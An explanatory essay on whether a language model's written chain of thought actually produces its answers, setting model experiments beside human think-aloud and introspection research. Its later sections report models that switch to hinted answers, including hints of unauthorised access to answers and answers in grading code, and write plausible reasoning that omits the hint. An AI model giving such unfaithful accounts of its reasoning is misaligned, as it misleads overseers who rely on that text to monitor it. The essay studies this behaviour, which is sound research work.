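# Does written reasoning drive a language model's answers? Evidence from gesture, self-explanation and think-aloud research

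## What would it mean for written reasoning to drive an answer?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, often writes out several steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. This text usually reads like the working a student shows in an exam, and people who build or supervise these systems read it to find mistakes and watch for unwanted behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the text produces the answer or only accompanies an answer the model reaches some other way. Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people, in experiments on thinking aloud, explaining things to oneself and the gestures that go with speech.

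In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt contained a sample question with a bare answer, the model answered 27. When the sample included worked steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and it answered 9. This comparison shows that including worked steps in the prompt led to a better answer, but not that the model's own written calculations did. We can't tell from the text whether the model had already computed 9 before it wrote the first calculation.

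### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Once the model has written "= 3", that 3 is part of the input for everything that follows, just like the 23 and the 20 in the question.

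Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally between input and output. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a design that computes activations in a stack of layers at each token's position. Later positions can draw on the activations at earlier positions as well as on the tokens themselves, so a model can carry a partly formed answer forward without putting it into words. But as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), information in a Transformer can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a written token, so a long enough series of steps has to pass through the text.

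Wei and colleagues obtained their chains of thought by prompting. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought by default because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. The reward usually depends on the final answer and does not depend on the content of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues compare the text to activations, since training shapes both only through what they contribute to the result. Such training favours text that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, whether or not it describes anything correctly.

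To look beyond the text, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read one piece of information, such as the coming answer, from a model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to two large reasoning models. The probes could read the final answer from the activations far earlier than an automated reader could identify it from the text, especially on easy recall questions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it does not settle whether the model is using it.

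### Three causal pictures

In a causal chain, the question leads to the text and the text leads to the answer. The model gets from 23 apples to 9 through the words, and different words would have led to a different answer. With a common cause, a hidden process settles the answer and also generates the text, so changing the written 3 to a 4 would still leave the answer at 9. This would usually amount to post-hoc rationalisation, in which a model writes text to justify an answer already settled. Both routes can also operate together, with the question alone inclining the model towards some answer and the written steps strengthening or correcting it.

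A common cause is possible even for simple sums. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Claude gave that description after the answer, so it is not a chain of thought, but it shows that a model can write textbook working that does not match its own computation.

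A correct and plausible text therefore fits all three pictures. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in right answers and found the reasoning correct in 48. A causal chain would produce this result, because sound steps lead to right answers. But a hidden process good enough to reach 9 will also tend to write good working for 9, and a mixture of the two would look the same. Reading the text more closely does not show which picture is right. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning. They argue that human judgement measures only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

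Researchers can distinguish a causal chain from a common cause by changing the written steps, holding everything else fixed and checking whether the answer changes. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* They also varied the instruction around each question while leaving the question and the steps alone. On additions of six- and nine-digit numbers, the model scored 78.2% with its own steps, 76.8% with perfect steps and 76.4% with steps whose digits the researchers had replaced at random, but a wrong suggestion in the instruction cut accuracy to 22.8%. This fits a common cause, since the answers depended on the instruction and hardly at all on the steps. On school word problems, the results fit a causal chain. Perfect steps raised the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 100% and corrupted steps lowered it to 1.8%, while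 changes to the instruction made almost no difference.

Whether written reasoning drives the answer therefore depends on the task, and it seems to depend on training too. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-4 and on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes a long exploratory passage and then a shorter worked solution. Corrupting the steps left GPT-4's score at 99.4%, while corrupting DeepSeek-R1's worked solution lowered its score from 99.6% to 27.8%. Corrupting only the exploratory passage had almost no effect, but the exploration may still have mattered, because any useful results from it were already in the worked solution.

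The same text can drive an answer at first and then have little further effect on it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked at cases where reasoning had clearly raised a model's confidence in its answer. Often a single sentence settled the answer well before the reasoning ended, and later sentences changed little, including those in which the model appeared to check its work.

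### Four questions about one text

We can ask four questions about a model's written reasoning: whether the text affects the answer, whether its meaning matters, whether it is accurate, and whether it is complete. People often confuse these questions, but answering yes to one doesn't answer the others.

Whether written reasoning affects an answer is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Suppose a model subtracts 20 from 23 and adds 6 in its activations, then writes down those same two steps. The text is accurate but doesn't affect the answer, which would still be 9 without it. Now suppose a user mentions a professor who favours answer C. The model writes three arguments for C that it would not otherwise have written, and it picks C because of them. The text drives this answer, but it never mentions the professor, whose view led the model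 to write those arguments.

Written reasoning can also affect an answer through something other than its meaning. Each extra token gives the model more computation before it must answer, and *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) treats this as a rival to the view that models use the facts and intermediate values in the text. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic school mathematics, where a program can check every written step. One model, trained on reasoning texts with 10% shuffling, got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, against 58.0% for a model trained on clean texts, although none of its own reasoning texts passed the check. With 30% shuffling, the figure fell to 27.8%, so order and content did matter to some extent. These results show that text can accompany good performance, and perhaps support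 it, without being a valid derivation.

A chain of thought is usually called faithful to the degree that it correctly represents what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any readable account of so large a computation leaves something out. Anthropic's researchers found that faithfulness varied within one model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step that it wrote down. But it sometimes wrote as if it had calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no trace of that calculation.

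*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, under which a faithful text must reason correctly, make a causal difference and disclose all the relevant causes. It describes a model that writes 16 for the hypotenuse of a triangle, then uses the correct 13 without comment and gets the perimeter right. Something outside the written steps must have supplied the 13, so the text fails on any definition. But requiring correctness also means that a text counts as unfaithful when it accurately records a bad calculation that led the model to a wrong answer. For a question about causes, the narrower definition, which leaves out correctness, is better.

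Completeness is harder to satisfy. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few sentences cannot describe everything that happened in the model. This is partly right, but if the omitted influence decided the answer, anyone who relies on the text will predict the model's behaviour wrongly, whether the text is called incomplete or unfaithful.

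### Direct and indirect effects

Written reasoning mediates a cause's effect on an answer when the cause changes the reasoning, which in turn changes the answer. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates mediation with a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill's suspected direct effect is to raise the risk of clots, but it also lowers that risk indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The total effect combines these opposing effects, so it doesn't reveal the size of either.

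Pearl's definitions carry over to a model that receives a hint. Let R(1) be the reasoning that the model writes when the prompt contains the hint, and R(0) the reasoning that it writes without the hint. Let Y(h, r) be the chance of answer A when the model receives prompt h, with or without the hint, followed by reasoning r. Then, averaged over questions and runs:

Total effect = Y(1, R(1)) − Y(0, R(0))

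Direct effect = Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))

Indirect effect = Y(0, R(1)) − Y(0, R(0))

The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint changes but the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the prompt stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with what the model would have written with the changed hint. The figures below are invented.

| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning taken from | Chance of answer A (invented) |
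|---|---|---|
| Absent | a run without the hint | 0.20 |
| Present | a run with the hint | 0.70 |
| Present | a run without the hint | 0.30 |
| Absent | a run with the hint | 0.60 |

The hint's total effect is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Its direct effect is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Its indirect effect, through the written reasoning, is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, which is four fifths of the total.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the invented figures were chosen that way. Pearl shows that they add up in linear systems but can fail to in others. If both swapped runs had given 0.20, the direct and indirect effects would both be zero, but the total effect would still be 0.50. This might happen if the model's reasoning were "the suggestion in the question checks out", which can change the answer only when the question contains a suggestion.

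The 0.40 measures only how one hint's influence reaches the answer, not how far the text drives the answer in general. It also does not show whether the reasoning mentions the hint, since the reasoning could carry the whole effect without naming it. Zaman and Srivastava made these swaps with three small models, using only reasoning that did not appear to mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for every model and every set of questions. However, the automated judge that sorted the texts had missed about two thirds of the mentions that human readers found, so some of these texts probably did name the professor, which makes the size of the effect less certain than the soundness of the method.

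Researchers can't run the full set of swaps on people. They would need the same person to face the question afresh both with and without the hint, and they can't transfer a train of thought from one occasion to another.

### The same question about people

Psychologists have had to use other designs, in three relevant bodies of research. In think-aloud studies, people voice their thoughts during a task without explaining them. Ericsson and Simon proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that speaking this way changes people's thinking only if the instructions call for information they would not otherwise attend to. In self-explanation studies, learners explain material or their own steps to themselves, and the experimenter tests whether this helps them learn more. Gesture research compares what people convey with their hands with what they say. It focuses especially on gesture-speech mismatches,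 which are explanations in which the gestures convey different information from the words they accompany.

The think-aloud literature also has two terms for assessing a report, reactivity and veridicality. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, call a report reactive if being asked to produce it changes the person's thinking or performance. They call it veridical if it matches the thought process it describes. A report can fall short by omission, when the person leaves out thoughts that occurred, or by commission, when the person describes thoughts that did not occur. In a chain of thought, omission corresponds to the question of completeness and commission to the question of accuracy.

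Reactivity is much easier to test than veridicality. An experimenter can compare how many right answers come from people who talk and from people who stay silent. Russo and colleagues observe that veridicality is nearly impossible to check without a second source of evidence about the thinking, recorded at the same time as the words. Gestures can sometimes provide that evidence for people, and activations can for models.

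## Does thinking aloud change performance?

In 1980, many psychologists dismissed verbal reports as introspection, a method they considered discredited. Ericsson and Simon responded that year with a theory of how people produce such reports. They used it to predict when talking would disturb a person's thinking and what the talk would leave out.

Their account begins with short-term memory, a small store of perhaps four familiar items that holds whatever a person is attending to. People can voice what is in this store, but not a step that never passes through it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head may hold the 17, the 45, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765, and could say any of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7 and has nothing to report about how it came to mind.

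Practice makes more steps automatic in this way. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which then runs faster but no longer exposes its intermediate results. A beginner may therefore be able to report steps that an expert can't. But in a later article, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon cite studies in which experts still voiced a good deal of planning and evaluation.

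### Three levels of verbalisation

At Level 1, people say aloud what they already hold in words or numbers, as in mental arithmetic. At Level 2, they first have to put something into words, such as an image or the position of a puzzle piece. Ericsson and Simon predicted that Level 1 would not change the course or speed of thinking, and that Level 2 would slow people down but leave the course of their thinking largely unchanged. At Level 3, the instructions make people select, infer or explain, for instance by giving a reason for every move. They then have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which may change the course of their thinking.

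The 1980 article reviews experiments that fit these predictions. In one, by Karpf, people had to work out which feature of a pair of printed letters mattered, such as size or colour. Those who thought aloud solved as many problems as a silent group but took about 50% longer, as expected at Level 2. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. People who had to state a reason for each move needed fewer moves and did better on a harder version afterwards. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave their reasons silently did as well as those who spoke them. Finding reasons seems to have helped, and saying them aloud added little.

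Because so much depends on the instruction, Ericsson and Simon recommend telling people to concentrate on the task and just say their thoughts aloud. They also recommend practice on simple problems such as 24 × 36, because people, especially students, expect to have to explain themselves. A good protocol consists of fragments like "carry the 2" and "let's see". People who explain their thinking to a listener correct mistakes and fill in gaps, and they tend to choose a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. By this standard, the worked steps in the cafeteria example look more like an explanation than thinking aloud.

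### Talking compared with silence

Ericsson later helped test the theory on much more evidence. In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts during a task with people who worked silently. Plain thinking aloud had an average correlation with performance of −0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. They could not distinguish this from zero, even after allowing for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed reliably better than those who worked silently. All the reporting procedures tended to lengthen solution times.

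These results support the distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them. But an average effect of zero could mean that thinking aloud never changes performance, or that it helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

Russo and colleagues had found signs of the second possibility. They gave 24 students four tasks, and each student worked silently on one task, thought aloud on another and recalled their thoughts afterwards on the other two. In the gambles task, students saw two chances of winning different sums and had to choose the one with the higher expected payoff, which meant multiplying in their heads. In Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, they had to complete visual patterns.

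| Task | Accuracy when thinking aloud, compared with silence | Average time on correct answers, silent → aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 percentage points lower | 14.8 → 15.9 seconds |
| Solving anagrams | No reliable change | 14.2 → 20.4 seconds |
| Choosing between two gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 33.8 → 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | No reliable change | 35.8 → 38.4 seconds |

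Only the longer times for anagrams and gambles were statistically reliable. The theory gave some reason to expect trouble with addition, where people must hold partial sums in memory, and with Raven's matrices, where they must turn pictures into words. It gave no reason to expect a change in accuracy on the gambles. Russo and colleagues suggest, in explanations they call speculative, that speaking competed with memory during addition and that students who knew someone was listening took fewer shortcuts in the tedious multiplication.

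Performance changed considerably on two of the four tasks, but the average difference between talking and silence over all four was not reliable. A pooled average can hide such changes. Each accuracy figure comes from only six students, so I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of the changes. Russo and colleagues' advice holds up better. They recommend that researchers run a silent control group for their own task instead of relying on theory to rule out reactivity.

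The effects of thinking aloud can also differ between people. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which older adults gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices by thinking aloud, while younger adults gained nothing. Thinking aloud made no difference to three other tasks, including mental multiplication. In their own work with older adults, Double and Birney found that asking for confidence ratings during Raven's matrices helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not.

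### Accurate answers and accurate reports

Comparing people's scores with and without verbalising shows whether verbalising affects performance, but not whether their reports are accurate. Russo and colleagues point out that most of a report could be wrong without any change in task accuracy, because people are unlikely to misreport the solution itself. And if the request to talk changes how someone thinks, their score might change even though they describe that thinking perfectly.

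For this reason Russo and colleagues tested veridicality separately, but only for reports that students gave after solving a problem silently. They used the think-aloud protocols as a benchmark. Students who could see only their own answers while recalling their thoughts made far fewer statements than students who thought aloud (4.6 against 17.7 per problem on Raven's matrices), which suggests forgetting. But students who could see the original sum made 13.3 statements about each addition problem, against 10.1 from those who thought aloud. Some of these statements were probably reconstructions, since anyone looking at a sum can work out which steps they ought to have taken. The benchmark is imperfect because the students who thought aloud may have left steps out, and the experiment did not test whether what they said was veridical.

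The same limit applies to models, but answering without written reasoning restricts a model more than staying silent restricts a person. A silent person can still reason step by step in inner speech, but a model that has to answer at once cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it. It would therefore not be surprising if written reasoning helped models a lot and thinking aloud did not help people, even if the words described the reasoning equally accurately in both cases.

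### When words get in the way

Some thinking may suffer when people put it into words. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied insight problems, which most people can solve but tend to get stuck on before the answer suddenly comes to them. In one example, a boy's father dies in a car accident, and the doctor who sees the boy in hospital exclaims that he is the doctor's own son. The doctor is his mother, but the riddle doesn't give the doctor's sex, and people may not think of her. Everyone knows that doctors can be mothers, so the difficulty is in recalling it. Schooler and colleagues proposed that talking draws attention to steps people can easily describe and away from a memory search they can't describe.

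In the first experiment, students worked on each problem for two minutes. Some then spent 90 seconds writing down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword, and all of them returned to the problem. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group 45.8%. A second experiment added a group with no interruption, to check whether the crossword had helped by giving students a rest. The writing group solved 37.3%, the crossword group 47.5% and the uninterrupted group 51.2%, so the rest does not explain the gap.

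The evidence that the writing itself caused the harm is weaker. In both experiments, the writers had solved somewhat fewer problems before the interruption, although in at least the first experiment this early difference was not reliable on its own. All the students knew the procedure in advance, so expecting to report their strategies may have changed how they worked. On one problem, a few students wrote down the correct solution without recognising it.

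Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler had earlier found a similar effect on memory for faces, which they named verbal overshadowing. People watched a film of a bank robbery, then some wrote a description of the robber while others listed American states and capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up.

Later studies suggested a smaller effect, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which all registered their plans in advance (*Registered replication report*). Participants described the robber immediately after the film, did a crossword for 20 minutes and then saw the line-up. Those who had described him were 4% less likely to identify him than a control group. The protocol had put these steps in the wrong order by mistake, and 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again with the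 crossword before the description. This time the participants who described the robber were 16% less likely to identify him. The effect is real, but it depends heavily on when people write the description.

*Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013) summarises Ericsson and Simon's reply to findings like these. They argued that the experimenters had not followed the guidelines for thinking aloud, because they prescribed what people had to say. The wording of the face experiment supports this. Alogna and colleagues told participants to "describe all of his different facial features" and to continue for the full five minutes. Few people would list a robber's features unprompted, so this is a Level 3 instruction. The reply also applies to the first two insight experiments, which asked students for their approach and strategies.

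Directing people to a particular kind of thought does not explain all the evidence that thinking aloud changes performance. In two further experiments, Schooler and colleagues asked people to talk while they worked, without directing what they thought about. Talking still reduced the number of insight problems they solved, but did not affect their performance on problems that needed no insight. Russo and colleagues' addition task also used plain thinking aloud.

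Ali and Peebles designed their experiment with the reply in mind. They chose line graphs because everything the students needed was in front of them and easy to put into words, and they asked students to say their thoughts without explaining them. They divided 60 students into four groups. One group studied each graph silently before saying what it showed, and the other three thought aloud throughout. The silent group interpreted more graphs correctly than the basic think-aloud group. Results did not clearly change when students thinking aloud were left alone in the room or asked for a summary at the end. The experiment is a fair counterexample to the claim that plain thinking aloud is always harmless, but groups of 15 are too small to make it the definitive demonstration that Ali and Peebles call it.

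The reply also risks being circular. When another researcher presented protocols in which talking had apparently changed people's thinking, Ericsson and Simon answered that the speakers had been explaining themselves to others, and they took the change as support for their distinction. That answer is good only if we can classify the instruction before we see its effect, because otherwise no result could count against the theory.

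### Tasks on which reasoning hurts models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which a chain of thought would make models perform worse. They adapted six tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people's performance, and compared models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. The models did clearly worse with a chain of thought on three of the six tasks.

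In the first task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules. In the second, a face recognition task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five candidates who all fitted the same verbal description. In the third, the model learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature gave the right category for eight of the ten vehicles, and the licence plate was unique to each vehicle. The table gives results for the three models that did all three tasks.

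| Task and measure | GPT-4o, direct → chain of thought | Claude 3 Opus, direct → chain of thought | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings: accuracy (chance 50%) | 87.5% → 64.4% | 70.7% → 62.7% | 65.9% → 67.7% |
| Faces: accuracy (chance 20%) | 64.0% → 51.2% | 44.0% → 29.6% | 97.8% → 94.8% |
| Vehicles: passes needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

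Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small gain on the letter strings was not reliable. Liu and colleagues give most prominence to a larger drop of 36.3 percentage points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o answering directly to 57.7% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the same selection of problems. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points is better evidence, because the larger drop compares two different models and the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning to measure how much of the gap it caused. All of these models date from 2024 or before, and the drops may be smaller or absent in current ones.

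The vehicle task offers the best clue to why chain of thought hurt performance. With it, GPT-4o stayed at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. People who have to explain their classifications also tend to look for a general rule. When the researchers explicitly told the models to match licence plates, chain-of-thought performance rose to the level of direct answering. This suggests that writing out the reasoning lowered performance by steering the models towards the rule. The test doesn't quite establish this, because the new instruction may also have influenced the answers directly rather than through the written reasoning.

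On the other three tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent harm from a chain of thought, which they attribute to differences between people and models. One task asked whether two statements contradicted each other. People get worse at this after trying to explain how both statements could be true, but the participants in the original study had no training in logic, while models' training text contains a great deal of it. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's score rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of questions, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which had done well without one, lost a few points.

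Another task was to judge how much water one of two differently shaped cups needed for the water in both to reach the rim at the same angle when tilted. People do better if they imagine the movement than if they reason in words. A chain of thought made no reliable difference to any of the five models. Liu and colleagues argue that the models, which have no experience of moving a cup, lacked the ability to imagine the movement, so reasoning in words could not disrupt it.

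The last task was choosing the best of four apartments. In the original study, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. A model can refer back to every fact in its prompt. With a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly better than the others. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but mainly because it often gave no answer.

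Human failures seem to be a useful guide to where a chain of thought will lower a model's performance. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results, from all six tasks, with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and chain-of-thought answers. None of 100,000 random samples of the earlier results showed as large an average drop. However, the 50 results are not independent, because they come from only six tasks. Relying on human failures will also miss tasks that trouble models but not people.

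The explanations for the three exceptions are plausible but untested. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the difficulty. In the apartment task, for example, a model that had to rely on a separate memory, without all the facts in its prompt, might deliberate as badly as people did.

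## Do people and models name what influenced their answers?

To test whether people correctly identify what led them to an answer, an experimenter needs to know at least one of the causes in advance. Psychologists and AI researchers use much the same design. They add a possible influence, such as a hint, and check that it made a difference by comparing answers given with and without it. Then they see whether the person or model mentions it.

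The comparison is essential because even experimenters are poor at guessing what will influence people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) chose situations in which they expected people to misjudge what had affected them. Most of the things the researchers expected to have an effect had none.

In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For instance, learning "ocean-moon" was supposed to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had given it, students said things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pair, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs.

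That may have been true for some of them. If 10% of students name Tide without any cue, about half of those who named it after the cue would have done so anyway. The comparison shows that the cue influenced the group and that hardly anyone mentioned it, but it can't show which students were wrong.

### Explanations that an outsider could give

The best-known example in Nisbett and Wilson's article is a much older experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people at first failed to find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds.

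When asked how they had thought of the solution, people said things like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that Maier's hint, the moving cord, had helped. But Maier had first shown some people another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them credited the twirled weight and denied that the moving cord had played any part. This makes it doubtful that even the people who correctly named the moving cord remembered its effect. They may just have thought it a likely cause.

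In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by remembering how they decided. The quality of the knit is a more plausible reason for liking a pair of stockings than its place on a table. If this is right, people who were never in the experiment should give much the same explanations as those who were.

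Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and rated the applicant in four ways. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged how each fact had affected their ratings. A second group, the observers, did not see the file and predicted how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

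| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the facts' actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathetic to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This demanding standard is useful for models too.

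The correlations are less reliable than they look because each compares only five averages, one for each fact, which makes the low ones imprecise. Averaging also hides any reader who correctly described her own unusual reaction. These limits don't as easily explain the close agreement between readers and observers on the first three ratings, because both groups were mostly wrong, and in the same direction.

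### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

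People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for unswapped faces. Some people cited a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so some trace of that decision had survived.

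This is stronger evidence than the stockings experiment that people can invent fluent, confident explanations. But the experimenters changed the outcome after the choice instead of planting a cause before it. The result shows that people can explain a choice they didn't make, but not how often they are wrong about the reasons for their actual choices.

### Objections to the human evidence

People might have known what influenced them and then forgotten, since the contents of short-term memory are soon replaced. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, and they accept that people might do better if someone interrupted them mid-decision and told them to watch their own thinking. Forgetting the influence itself can't explain the main results, since the students remembered the word pairs and the shoppers could see where the stockings lay. But they could have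 forgotten a passing thought that connected the influence to the answer.

The questions may also have produced bad answers. Asking people why they chose a pair of stockings implies that they had a reason, and a polite person may give one even though there was no good reason to choose between identical pairs. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, go much further, arguing that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up once we allow for demand characteristics, which are cues about how the experimenter wants people to respond. They also reject the comparison with observers as a test of self-knowledge. That test is weak at least where both groups are right, as with intelligence, because someone who remembers the real cause and someone who guesses it will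 give the same answer.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, question whether position was the cause. Shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the one before. If they tended to favour the later pair, they would usually choose one on the right, but position would have mattered only because it set the order of the comparisons. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested something similar. A shopper who said "this pair seemed better" would be correctly reporting the last comparison she made. This objection seriously weakens the stocking study as evidence that people don't know why they chose as they did. But her explanation would still leave out the order, which an outsider would need to know to predict her choice.

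*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case in two ways. They expect people to observe the causes of a decision in themselves, rather than the process of deciding. They also confuse introspection, or observing one's own mind, with reasoning about it or remembering it afterwards. On this view, a shopper could observe her own deciding perfectly well and still not know what caused her choice. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it gives no reason to trust people's explanations, because people who ask "why did you choose that?" usually want to know the causes.

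### Hints in a model's prompt

Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint as often as they like, and the model has no memory of earlier attempts. This lets researchers find individual cases in which the hint probably changed the answer, although a model's answers also vary somewhat by chance.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this design to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning problems with multiple-choice answers. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible explanations for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found one that mentioned what had influenced the answer.

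Those models wrote their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six types of hint:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- an answer that the model had apparently given earlier in the conversation
- a visual mark next to the correct answers in the examples
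- the answer in metadata attached to the question
- the answer in code for grading the question
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

They counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer after the hint was added. Averaged across the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the message about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1.

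Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain these omissions. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are not estimates for current models. The hints were also simple enough for a model to use without any written work, whereas it may have to write about a more complicated one to use it.

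### Contradictory answers without a hint

A model might treat a planted hint differently from the influences it meets in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided hints by asking questions in reversed pairs. For instance, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and its reasoning in the printed example correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is yes. Its reasoning in the printed example was instead that "south of" meant little for places on different continents.

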